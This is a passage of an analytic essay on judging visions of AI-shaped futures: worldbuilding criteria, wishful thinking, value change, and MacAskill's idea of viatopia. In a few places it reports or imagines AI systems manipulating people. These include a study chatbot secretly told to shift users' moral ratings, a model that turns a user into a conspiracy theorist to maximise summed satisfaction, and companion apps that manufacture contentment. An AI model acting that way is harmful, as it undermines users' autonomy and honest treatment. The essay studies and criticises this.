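| Coherent | has goals that are compatible | Doubtful, since patients want private therapists and the centre wants information |
| Plausible | rests on evidence that it could work | Doubtful, since rival powers would have to trust a shared system |
| Tangible | is clear and detailed | Yes, since readers can picture a lesson with an Avatar |
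| Relevant | says what people do and are responsible for | Partly, since what matters most is who can overrule the centre |
| Nuanced | says which goals matter more | The team admits that problems remain, which is not yet a ranking |
| Motivational | makes people want to act | For some, but it may alarm anyone who distrusts central power |
| Shared | has wide support | Seven academics agreed on it, and the judges liked it |

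The entries in the right-hand column are open to dispute. For example, the team could answer the doubt about coherence by letting patients switch off their therapist's connection. That would also change the imagined world, because the centre could no longer use what people tell their therapists to notice an epidemic of loneliness. The change would improve the vision but probably make it harder to win support for.

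Nearly all the criteria concern the quality of a description. Only "sustainable" directly requires the future to be good, and it takes the principles of sustainability as given. A tyrant's plan for a thousand-year empire could be bold, coherent, detailed and popular. Meeting the criteria makes a vision easier to examine, but people still need their own reasons for or against it.

### How people rate worlds they might live in

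In the late 1990s, the ecological economist Robert Costanza asked several hundred people to rate four visions of the coming century. He derived them from two questions: does society rely on new technology to overcome shortages of resources, and does technology in fact overcome them? People rated how desirable it would be to live in each world, from −10 to +10, and judged each on its own. The averages were roughly as follows:

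| | Technology overcomes the shortages | It does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society relies on technology | Star Trek: +2.5 | Mad Max: −8 |
| Society limits its consumption | Big Government: +1 | Ecotopia: +6 |

The design is better than a simple popularity contest because it describes each policy twice, once where its main assumption is true and once where it is false, which lets us compare the policies' expected scores. If *p* is the chance that technology overcomes the shortages, relying on it has an expected score of 2.5*p* − 8(1 − *p*), while limiting consumption has *p* + 6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.9, so by these ratings, relying on technology is the better policy only if it is more than about 90 percent likely to work.

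The contest organisers in effect asked for only one column of such a table, the one in which things go well. An entrant could add the other column by writing a second story. For "Core Central", this story would be set in a year when the central system gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the Avatars repeat it in every classroom.

Costanza's numbers are less reliable than the arithmetic done with them. His respondents were volunteers, and many had come to hear him speak or found the survey online. The labels also affect the ratings. "Big Government" is a loaded name, at least in America, for a society that turns out to have been more careful than necessary. Had he called it "Better Safe", it might have scored +3, and relying on technology would then have been worse at every value of *p*.

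### Wanting a future and expecting it

People who like a described future may also overestimate how likely it is. Psychologists call this desirability bias, or wishful thinking. In 1953 Francis Irwin showed people packs of ten cards, told them how many were marked, and asked them to guess whether the next card would be marked. They guessed "marked" more often when a marked card would win them a point than when it would lose them one, although the packs were the same.

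A later study suggests that experience does not remove the bias. Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked fans of American football to predict results in every week of the 2008 season. The fans were too optimistic about the teams they liked, even though they could earn money for accuracy. They learned the results each week but were still as biased after four months as after four weeks.

Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl's 2007 review of the experiments found a consistent effect on guesses like those in Irwin's card game, but little good evidence of one on numerical estimates of probability. A panel that asks "How likely is this, from 0 to 100?" may therefore get more sober answers than one that asks "Will this happen?"

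None of these experiments involved societies decades away. The bias could be larger there, because there are no weekly results and little other evidence to correct it. A team that has spent three months giving its world a history, a soundtrack and a first-person story is also a poor judge of whether that world is plausible. The simplest precaution is to have one group judge how plausible a world is and another judge how much they would like to live there, and to show engineers and historians the timeline without the stories.

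Hope can also be useful, because a person who thinks disaster is certain has little reason to try. Aguirre and Yelizarova want people to believe there is something worth working for. A hopeful story motivates people best if it shows the work needed to reach the good future.

### What a picture leaves out

Some design researchers object that visions of the future hide political choices. A concept car or a model home shows what technology can do, but it also reflects decisions about who drives, who cooks and what the household can afford. Those choices are easy to miss because the designer presents them as background.

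Some designed visions are openly political. In 1931 a group of Swedish architects published *acceptera*, a manifesto that contrasted a modern, standardised "A-Europe" with a backward "B-Europe" of scattered farms and old customs. The Social Democratic party's publishing branch distributed it, so readers knew whose vision it was, even if they objected that people in B-Europe might not have wanted to be modernised.

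The friendly Avatars in "Core Central" are a harder case, because a drawing of a kind, human-looking doctor encourages trust in the system behind her before anyone has asked who controls it. Omissions matter too. The futures researcher Josefin Wangel found that even radical backcasting studies tended to leave social life much as it is today. A worldbuilder could likewise describe a future with AGI, fusion power and holidays on the Moon, and still assume that daughters look after their ageing parents.

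The objection counts most against a single polished vision that its makers show to a passive audience, not against detail itself. A story about a nurse's working day hides far less than "AI should benefit everyone", because the story at least mentions who gets up at five. *Switch! Energy Futures*, a Swedish design project on electricity use, presented five conflicting futures instead of one, through objects and first-person stories. One future had technical solutions that required no sacrifice from anyone, and another had open disobedience over energy. The designers then invited engineers, historians and others to unpack the objects, interpret them and argue about them.

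Inviting more people to tell the stories helps, although the organisers still frame the exercise. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, announced a workshop in Montreal at which participants would draw on their own experience to imagine technology, as an alternative to visions from governments and billionaires. The organisers already had four futures they strive for, including one "attuned to nature" and one with "equitable innovations". They stated these openly, so participants can challenge them, though it would take some confidence to argue in that room for a conflicting wish, such as cheaper flights.

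### Role-play as a check on the author

A single author also decides how everybody in the imagined world behaves. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, lists four further weaknesses of fiction as a guide to life with AI. Writers have to entertain, they tend to give AI a body because bodies are easier to picture, some groups' stories get little attention, and nobody holds writers responsible for misleading people. The humanoid Avatars may be an example of the second weakness. A system that sets insurance prices from a warehouse could affect people's lives as much as a robot therapist, but it is less interesting to illustrate.

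Experts writing within one discipline usually make better arguments, but Avin notes that their predictions tend to fare poorly, partly because each considers only some of the relevant factors. He recommends that experts and the public explore detailed scenarios together through role-play. His chapter led to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI development.

Role-play could test the weakest part of "Core Central", the step at which rival powers connect themselves to one system. Three players would act as the president of China, the president of the United States, and the head of the company that builds the Cores. In the written version they cooperate because the plot requires it. In the game, the Chinese president might refuse to connect first, and the company might offer each side a secret way to disconnect. If five groups played it and all five got stuck at this step, that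 chapter of the history would need rewriting.

A game like this tests whether a world could come about more than whether it would be good. To learn whether it would be good, organisers would also need to give players ordinary roles, such as a patient deciding what to tell an Avatar, and ask them afterwards whether they would want to stay in that world.

Avin warns that the game's results depend heavily on the players' expertise and the skill of the person running it, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail the conversation. The stakes also aren't real. A real president who gives up control of her country's infrastructure may lose office or start a war, while a player who does so loses nothing and can go home early. If all five groups reached an agreement, it would help to know whether they did so near the end of the session, when players may have agreed just to finish.

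## When values change before the future arrives

People choose a future by the values they hold now, but those who live in it may hold different ones, and the technology that made that future possible may have helped change their values. Lists of criteria, backcasts and worldbuilds all have this problem. Someone who plays a patient in "Core Central" for an afternoon judges that world by values she formed in this one. A woman who grew up there might judge it quite differently, partly because an Avatar taught her at school.

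*Future of Values. Some reflections* (2021), a post on a University of Turku blog, describes the worst case, in which a society could steer towards a moral catastrophe while its values changed so much that the people living in the catastrophe thought it morally perfect.

Technology has probably changed values before. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, mentions claims that the contraceptive pill changed sexual morality, and that ventilators and organ transplants led people to adopt the notion of brain death and new norms for treating the dying. AI systems could affect values more directly, because they can argue with people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall well-being. Both groups moved towards their chatbot's principles,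 and much of the shift remained two weeks later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The participants then discussed the acts with chatbots, one of which had secret instructions to change their ratings. With 26 participants, this chatbot argued for leniency on some acts and strictness on others. Their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness. Two weeks later the averages were 7.0 and 4.7. Conversations with a neutral chatbot had no such effect.

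Two weeks is too short to show how values change over a generation, and most chatbots are not instructed to change their users' morals. But some people may consult an AI adviser every day for decades, and nobody has tested how that would affect their values.

### What can change

Values can change in at least three ways:

- **What people value.** Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, while chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. Both examples come from Jeroen Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*.
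- **How they rank their values.** The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people put material security above freedom when goods are scarce, and that generations who grow up in plenty tend to reverse the order.
- **How they apply a value.** Privacy was once mainly about physical space and is now largely about information.

Not everyone accepts that all three happen. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz thinks that there are ten universal values, so only their ranking can change.

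The differences matter for a target such as the one that no adult should have to do more than 25 hours of paid and unpaid work a week. If people start to count visiting a lonely neighbour as work, officials can update the definition of work. If people come to rank achievement above leisure, the target will matter less to them. If they stop seeing work as a burden, the target will no longer have a purpose.

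People can also change their minds about a future because they learn new facts, without any change in their values. A man might oppose future A because he thinks he would be poor in it, then change his mind when he learns that incomes there are equal. A planner can allow for such cases by asking what people would want if they knew more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this only a partial solution, because it avoids the question of what to do when even well-informed people come to want different things.

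### Danaher's map of possible values

In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher proposes a systematic study of how axiologies, or theories of what is good and bad, might change. It would cover both how human values are likely to change (the descriptive question) and how they should change (the normative question). He thinks the descriptive question matters even to people who believe in eternal moral truths, since awareness of those truths changes. People who are sure that present values are correct also need to know what might threaten those values. Danaher complains that debates about the risks of technology often assume enormous technical change and almost no change in values.

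On his account, an axiology specifies four things:

- what is good or bad;
- whose good counts;
- how the goods and the beings rank, and which goods matter only as means;
- what attitude to take towards the goods, such as maximising or protecting them.

The "axiological possibility space" is vast because it contains every combination of these. Danaher mentions ten goods that might appear in an axiology, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship and money. Those ten alone can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and that figure doesn't include different views on whether animals count.

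He recommends studying how societies move through this space using history, comparisons between cultures, psychological experiments and structured group work. One of his models is the historian Ian Morris's theory that values depend on how a society gets its energy. For example, foragers had to share food and were fairly equal, while farming societies depended on heavy manual labour and came to justify hierarchy.

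Danaher replaces energy with intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve problems. He draws a triangle with an imaginary society at each corner:

| What the society relies on most | What its people value |
| --- | --- |
| Individual intelligence | Responsibility, self-determination, moral equality |
| Collective intelligence | Solidarity, common ownership, the common good |
| Artificial intelligence | Leisure, games, idleness, abundance |

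At the AI corner, machines do all the important thinking, people value human intelligence less, and humans at best benefit from what machines achieve. Future A would be close to this corner. Future B, where people use tools but keep the decisions, would be nearer the individual corner, and Future C would be nearer the collective corner. If Danaher is even roughly right, a country that chooses one of these futures also chooses the values its grandchildren will use to judge that choice.

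He calls the model informed speculation, and his diagram has a question mark after the values of the AI society. He also assumes that humans would remain the main beings whose good counts, which a society run by machines might not accept. The model suggests where values might go, not where they should, and he says it still needs a normative defence of the different corners.

### Hopster's real possibilities

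Danaher admits that his space contains absurdities, such as a society whose only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He would exclude them using psychology, history and philosophers' existing lists of goods. Hopster likes the first two but thinks the lists exclude too much. Sustainability does not reduce to any of Danaher's ten goods, so someone who relied on such a list in 1900 would have missed it.

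Hopster proposes limiting the study to "real possibilities", meaning those that could develop out of the world as it is at a particular time. They can become closer or more remote as the world changes. Nobody knows the state of the world completely, so in practice researchers have to look for "realistic" possibilities, which must meet two conditions:

1. Nothing researchers know rules the possibility out.
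2. Something they know supports it, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent.

The knee-scratchers meet only the first, while a society content without work meets both. Some retired people and heirs already live that way, which is a loose precedent. Hopster also thinks that moral norms often arise in response to the problems of living together. That would explain how values could change, since a society that doesn't need workers has less reason to praise hard work.

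Many realistic possibilities would remain, so Hopster borrows another step from climate research. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, judged it highly unlikely that the Gulf Stream would fail this century, but a failure would do so much harm that planners should consider it anyway. Hopster advises people to identify the value changes that would do the most harm, check whether they are realistic, and then design technology that can be adapted if they happen.

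This works better for the climate than for values. Almost everyone agrees that a flooded city is a harm. People disagree about whether losing all interest in work would be a harm, and those who had lost that interest would probably say it wasn't.

### An argument against distant targets

Value change is the basis of an argument against any target set for a distant date:

1. A target for 2060 is justified only if reaching it would be good for the people alive in 2060.
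2. What is good for them depends on their own values.
3. So present preferences can justify the target only if there is good reason to expect those people to share the values behind it.
4. There is no good reason to expect this.
5. So present preferences cannot justify the target.

The values of 2060 depend partly on which target a government chooses, so it cannot simply forecast those values and choose a target to suit them. If it aims for A, it may raise a generation that loves leisure, and if it aims for B, one that loves responsibility. The Turku post concludes that knowing future values cannot settle the matter and that people have to decide now which future is ethically tenable.

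Premise 1 leaves out everyone who lives between now and 2060, though a target may be worth having for its effects in 2035. Premise 4 is too sweeping. The people of 2060 will almost certainly want to avoid hunger and pain, a desire Bell traced to human biology. The argument is therefore weak against a target that nobody should go hungry, and much stronger against one that prescribes how people should spend their days.

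Premise 2 is the most doubtful. If what is good for people depended entirely on their own values, the future described in the Turku post would not be a catastrophe, because its inhabitants approve of it. Anyone who finds the example disturbing probably thinks people can be mistaken about how well their lives are going. They then need a standard other than the inhabitants' opinion. Present opinion is the obvious candidate, but it has been a poor guide in the past. For a very long time, most societies were confident that women and slaves were morally inferior.

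### Content without work

Suppose future A has arrived by 2060. AI systems do the work, and people spend their days on gardens, games and long lunches. Nearly all say they are content. Many people today would pity them, somewhat as they might pity well-kept zoo animals.

To decide whether the pity is justified, we could judge A by values that are likely to last. The Turku post suggests starting from present judgments, finding the principles that explain them, and asking how those principles would apply in changed circumstances. In its example, scientists may prize simple explanations partly because human minds are limited. If computers become powerful enough, people may prefer complex models that predict better, while still caring about coping with the world.

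Jobs can be treated the same way. If people value them for the income, for being useful and for getting better at something, then income is no longer a reason in A, but the other two may well last. The pity is then justified if nobody in A is useful to anyone, but not if the residents teach one another's children and practise the violin for years. This is progress because it replaces a feeling with questions about what life in A is like.

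But a value can last without being good, as the long-held belief in natural inferiority shows. A government could also make its favourite values last by preventing people from questioning them. Hopster asks whether a long-lived value is a good sign of stability only when it has survived varied and critical scrutiny. Counting only such values would avoid the worst cases, but it would mean relying more on the scrutiny than on their age.

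### Asking the people affected

Others would let the residents of A judge it, since they at least know what it is like. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, call an experience "transformative" if it changes what people care about in ways they cannot fully anticipate. A lifetime without work could well be transformative, and people who have worked since they were twenty may be poor judges of it.

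Residents of very different futures might each approve of their own. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the idea that a law is good for people if it makes them better off by their own judgment. They argue that this test may give no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. The residents of A might be glad to be free of jobs, and the residents of B might be glad to have kept their responsibilities.

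Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same difficulty in simple mathematical models. In one, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He does not want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores +100. After three showings the total is

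−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him. His original preferences imply that it should never have started, but once he has changed, he would want it to continue indefinitely. The numbers do not show which preferences to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story, in which the influence seems desirable.

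Relying on the original preferences can also go badly. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If his AI assistant pushes him into it, he will hate the life he wanted. Similarly, if a country preserved jobs until 2060 because people in 2026 respected work, their grandchildren might hate the lives that result.

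A more cautious rule allows an influence only if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would protect Bob, and it would exclude A as long as people today object to it. But almost any large change ranks below doing nothing under some possible set of preferences, so the rule often recommends doing nothing. For a society, it is also unclear what doing nothing would mean while companies keep releasing better AI systems. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was impractically cautious.

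### How the residents came to be content

The remaining option is to judge how values change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that we cannot tell from satisfied preferences whether an AI system respected people or shaped what they wanted. They consider influence unavoidable and not always bad, since schools and public health campaigns also shape preferences on purpose, so they propose limits on it. For example, an AI system should not manipulate people or set their short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should still endorse the change in their preferences when they look back. Van de Poel similarly suggests that a change in beliefs about what is valuable may be justified when it comes from new information or experience.

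Future A could arrive in more than one way. In one history, towns try shorter working weeks for thirty years, critics publish their objections, some people return to their jobs, and most eventually decide that they prefer life without a job. In another, nearly everyone loses their job within three years, and companion apps trained to keep users satisfied tell them every evening that they are lucky. The residents might be equally content in both. Someone who judges by the process would give their approval a lot of weight in the first history and very little in the second.

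A calculation shows why. Suppose A is as likely to be good for its residents as bad, apart from how content they feel. Let *g* be the chance that they would be content if it were good, and *b* the chance that they would be content if it were bad. Once we learn that they are content, the chance that A is good for them is

*g* / (*g* + *b*)

If *g* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the result is 82 percent, so their contentment is good evidence. If the apps can make people content almost regardless, *g* might be 0.95 and *b* 0.9, and the result is 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent before anyone asked. Lee's test of causal independence uses a similar idea, that a fact is poor support for an arrangement that produced it.

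Asking the residents whether the apps had manipulated them might not help. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice its purpose. That evidence is indirect, because a person can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it. Kanwal and Tran require that people endorse the change, but they measure endorsement by the preferences a person ends up with, which the system may have shaped. The requirement is therefore of little use without the limit on manipulation.

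The same objection applies to the pity that people today feel. They grew up in economies that needed workers, with parents and teachers who praised hard work, so they would probably pity idle people whether or not idleness was bad for those people.

Manufactured contentment still has some value, because most people want to feel happy, and residents with the apps may be better off than they would be in despair. But their contentment does not show that they have lost nothing important. An experiment that could turn out either way would be better evidence. Researchers could offer randomly chosen residents a year in a real job, or a year with an adviser that argues against idleness, and see how many wanted to return to their old lives.

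Judging by the process also relies on present values, such as honesty and the freedom to criticise, and a fair process can still end badly. But it requires far less knowledge of what people will want in 2060, and it can produce a near-term target. For example, a country could decide that by 2028 no company may sell an AI companion that tries to change its users' views on work or government without telling them, and pay outside researchers to test the products. This would make the opinions of people who later lived in A better evidence, provided they still had other options, though it would not tell the country whether to aim for A.

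## Fixed goals, step-by-step improvement and waystations

A country that can't tell whether future A would be good does not have to choose it or reject it today. It can deal with the worst problems of the next few years and leave 2060 alone, or it can try to become a society that is better placed to judge. William MacAskill distinguishes three kinds of aim:

- **Utopia.** People work out what an ideal society would be like and head straight for it.
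- **Piecemeal improvement.** People solve the most urgent problems one at a time, with no picture of where society should end up. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering" in the 1940s, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later used "protopia" for a society that keeps getting a little better.
- **Viatopia.** People aim for an intermediate state from which they could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The word means roughly "by way of this place".

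In education, a utopian might design the perfect school of 2060. A follower of Popper would find out why so many ten-year-olds read badly and fix the cause. Someone aiming for viatopia would ask how to best prepare those children to decide, as adults, what schools are for.

The main strength of Popper's approach is that people can usually notice and undo a small reform that goes wrong. Its weakness is that a series of small improvements may lead to a state that no further small change would improve, even though a much better one is possible.

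### MacAskill's argument

The case for viatopia comes from Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay that MacAskill wrote for the non-profit where he is a research fellow. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives the same argument with footnotes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything. It would change life about as much as the evolution of our species did.
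2. Almost nobody has a positive vision of what should come after it.
3. Without one, markets and rivalry between states will determine the result, and there is little reason to expect anything close to the best possible.
4. People don't know enough to design an ideal society.
5. Solving problems one by one gives no way to choose between huge problems that arrive together.
6. People can often recognise a good intermediate position without knowing the destination.
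7. So society should aim for a good intermediate position.

Step 2 is too strong. MacAskill's footnotes list partial exceptions, including Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, about how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work, and Eric Drexler's "Paretopia", in which AI makes so much available that most people gain more from securing the abundance than from fighting over shares of it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts existing proposals into five clusters, and the Future of Life Institute's contest produced many more proposals.

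It is enough for MacAskill's argument that few visions cover who governs, who owns the AI systems and how society gets there. The survey supports this weaker claim. Its author finds that most visions describe a stable end point and skip the dangerous years before it, and that AI company leaders tend to promise cures and clean energy without answering questions of power.

A reader called Simon challenged step 3 in the comments. He cited two theorems of welfare economics to argue that markets might be the best route to a good future, provided that governments prevented a monopoly on superintelligence and taxed activities that harm others. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the first theorem shows only that, in a market without failures, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world with one delighted person and 8 billion miserable ones can meet that condition. According to the second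 theorem, markets can reach the best outcome if a government first redistributes wealth, perhaps radically, but then the redistribution may be the main reason the outcome is good.

Simon agreed that redistribution was necessary and suggested that ordinary taxes and transfers might still be enough. Even if they were, a parliament would have to decide how much to redistribute, and the equal incomes of future A are only one possible answer. So a country that relied on markets would also need some idea of what it was aiming for.

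Simon's other suggestion was to keep many types of society going and arrange for those with happier people to spread. Somebody would have to design this selection, because otherwise the societies that spread may be the ones best at recruiting or fighting.

### Is a waystation easier to identify than a utopia?

To support step 4, MacAskill points out that many of the utopias described since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian. David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, switching to viatopia doesn't help.

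MacAskill's examples are a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do but knows that an education will help, and lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. Both are convincing because people have seen what helped many teenagers and travellers. Nobody has seen a society develop superintelligence and reach an excellent future, so there is no comparable record to draw on.

Some waystations need no record, however. A society that has died out can't reach any good future, so it is safe to say that survival helps. Neither can a society whose ruler can never be removed or corrected, unless the ruler is right about everything. Step 6 therefore works best for avoiding irreversible disasters, and gives much less support to claims about which institutions would help people make moral progress.

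The argument also depends on how hard it is to reach a very good future. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill describes a common view he calls "easy eutopia", on which removing poverty, disease and dictatorship would get society most of the way to a very good future. He concedes that viatopia would not be very interesting if this were true, because society would probably get there anyway. He rejects easy eutopia because he thinks the best futures are far better than merely pleasant ones. Someone who would be content with a free and healthy world has less reason to want a waystation.

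### What "on track" means

When Rob Wiblin asked whether the idea of viatopia was vacuous, MacAskill answered that it is deliberately a framework for organising thought, but does rule some things out. Someone aiming for viatopia would not build an AI system that pursued one moral theory and then hand the world over to it.

He also gives an exact definition of a viatopia: a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. An outcome is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a coup spoils everything after it can count a paradise as a bad outcome if it was built by a benevolent dictator who took power that way.

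Suppose a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction 0. Three invented societies would then compare like this:

| Society | Prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 10 | 58 | Yes |
| Y | 45 for certain | 45 | No |
| Z | 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of extinction | 55 | Yes |

Society Y might be a peaceful, comfortable world that never gets much better. Many people would rather live there than in Z, which is nearly as likely to die out as to flourish. For people who reject this kind of arithmetic, MacAskill has a second definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. Neither Z nor X would meet it. The two definitions therefore justify different risks, and a government would have to choose between them.

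Nobody can calculate such figures for a real society, so people who want to know whether their country is getting closer to viatopia need something they can observe.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible viatopia. He adds that the reflection might not take long, since superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking.

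Stefan Torges's post *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought newsletter, November 2026) is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". This is a good distinction, because an AI system could collect every argument about life without work in an afternoon, but people might still need ten years of living that way to find out how it affected them.

A harder problem is how the reflection could begin. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that making humanity safe from catastrophe would probably require huge decisions, some of them irreversible, about matters such as world government, space settlement and the use of AI. These are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. It is also unclear who would have the authority to declare the reflection over.

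### Nozick's many communities

Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, does not require people to reach a common conclusion. Many communities pursue different ideals, people are free to leave their community, and no community may impose its ideal on another. Future C could develop into something like this if its communities let people move.

The framework can be a final aim or a waystation, depending on why someone supports it. If domination is wrong in itself, the communities should stay free for ever. MacAskill's version, a "morally exploratory world", is instead meant to let the best societies win out over time through people's free choices. If everyone freely moved to the same community, Nozick would have no complaint, but MacAskill would want to know whether it was the best one.

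*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) reviews writing on positive AI futures and concludes that Nozick's framework is arguably the closest thing to a consensus. The review covers writing by people in AI alignment, effective altruism, rationalism and the study of progress. These groups read one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people outside them, such as trade unionists or bishops, would accept.

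Ramsahoye's more useful contribution is an account of how the framework could fail. It depends on how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong cultures** | Sealed enclaves that nobody can leave | Many cultures, with free movement and moral progress |
| **Weak cultures** | Stagnation, with no shared way of life left to pass on | One culture takes over everywhere |

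Only the top right-hand cell describes what Nozick's supporters want. Measures against one danger can cause another. For example, a community that fears an AI-driven flood of foreign propaganda may screen every message from outside, and its children will then grow up without knowing the alternatives.

A world of free communities also needs somebody to enforce the right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions* notes that this enforcer must be able to overrule every community and that nobody can leave its jurisdiction.

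Free exit can also make shared goals harder to fund. In his interview, MacAskill discusses goods that many people care about a little, such as relieving poverty. A million people might each happily give a dollar if all the others did, since that would raise a million dollars, but each would be better off keeping the dollar while the others paid. Governments solve this problem with taxes. But people who can always move to a community without taxes can avoid paying, so Nozick's world might do less for the poor than most of its inhabitants wanted.

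### MacAskill's list

MacAskill's own suggestions for what viatopia contains begin with Rawls's "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. "Societal primary goods" are things a society would benefit from whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill suggests five:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological ability;
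- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that leave the parties worse off overall;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds five conditions that help a society steer:

- many different futures remain possible;
- people are able and willing to reflect on their values;
- better arguments tend to win in public debate;
- decision procedures help people get as much as possible of what they value;
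- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

He calls the list provisional and promises later essays on the details. As of 29 November 2026, none of the later titles in Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, mentioned viatopia. Several of the articles deal with parts of it, including how an international project to build AGI should work.

Mathers noticed that the list doesn't mention concentration of power. In the interview a month later, MacAskill's first main question about viatopia was how widely power is distributed. His others were who has power, including whether AI systems and future generations do, and when and how society makes its biggest decisions. He stressed that these questions matter more than his current answers.

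### Who could reject the items?

People can opt out of Rawls's personal primary goods but not MacAskill's societal ones. A monk, for example, can give away his money, but he still has to live in a society rich enough to fly delivery drones over his monastery. Societal primary goods therefore need wider agreement than personal ones.

| Item | Who might object | What could show that a society has it |
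| --- | --- | --- |
| Material abundance | People who think wealth corrupts | The poorest tenth can afford good food, housing and care |
| Low risk of catastrophe | Hardly anyone, until it costs them something | Independent teams try to cause a disaster in tests and fail |
| Many possible futures | People who are sure which future is right | A later parliament can still cancel today's decisions |
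| Reflection on values | Communities that regard doubt as a sin | People hear the best case against their views, and some change their minds |
| Better arguments win | People who expect to lose the argument | Listeners side with true claims even when the false side has the better AI speechwriter |

Low risk comes closest to being neutral between ends. Abundance is fairly neutral too, but it doesn't distinguish between the three invented futures, since any of them could be rich. Technology and coordination are useful for almost any purpose, including bad ones, such as a society's agreed plan to enslave its neighbours. MacAskill needs the steering conditions to prevent this, and people are most likely to disagree about those conditions.

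Wei Dai objected in a comment on MacAskill's essay that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that many adopt moral views partly for status. In his view, solving these problems would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

That is probably too much to ask. People who disagree about conclusions can still agree that a debate was unfair, for instance because one side chose the speakers. Researchers could also give both sides AI help and test debates on questions whose answers are known. If listeners picked the true side no more often than chance, nobody should trust such debates on questions of value. Passing the test would be weaker evidence in their favour, since skill in recognising facts may not carry over to values.

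### Is keeping options open a partisan aim?

Keeping many futures possible is not neutral, because it favours people who are unsure what is good over people who are certain. MacAskill himself mentions religious believers who might find it abhorrent even to consider another position. To them, a society that keeps asking what is good has already made a serious mistake. Almost everybody also wants some options closed. For example, few people would count it as a loss if no future society could bring back slavery.

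*Mapping Positive Visions* also notes that a permanent rule against permanent rules breaks itself. It suggests making the rule hard but not impossible to amend, like a constitution, though a rule can be so hard to amend that it is effectively permanent. It further defends the rule on the grounds that people who have to commit to something should prefer the commitment that lets them correct the most mistakes later.

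This is a good reason for anyone who thinks they may be wrong, and history suggests that everyone should think so. But it depends on a view about human fallibility, and defenders of viatopia would do better to argue for that view openly than to present their aim as neutral.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed going further, with "viatopia all the way down", a society that never adopts a final answer about how to live. This would protect people from settling on a future that only seemed wonderful. But since this waystation would be permanent, its supporters would have to show that it is a good place to live, as they would for any other destination.

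### Faster or slower AI?

MacAskill's main example of a conflict is how fast to develop AI. Faster development could bring cures and abundance sooner, while slower development would leave time to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. His list includes both sets of benefits without weighting them, so readers cannot use it to resolve the conflict.

MacAskill thinks piecemeal improvement cannot settle the question either, because its followers, protopians, may focus on visible evils such as disease and poverty and rush ahead. Wiblin replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate and that protopians have no way to rank it against the other problems.

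A calculation suggests that they do have one. Suppose waiting a year costs *L* lives that new medicines would have saved, but lowers the chance of human extinction by *r*. If extinction would cost *N* lives, waiting is better when

*r* × *N* > *L*

If *L* is 10 million and *N* is the 8 billion people now alive, waiting is better if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 800. A follower of Popper who cared only about living people could therefore favour slower AI. If *N* also includes 792 billion future people, a reduction of just over 1 in 80,000 is enough. The aims differ more in how much weight they give to people who don't exist yet than in method. MacAskill's view that avoiding a permanently bad future matters more than quick benefits gives weight to these future people.

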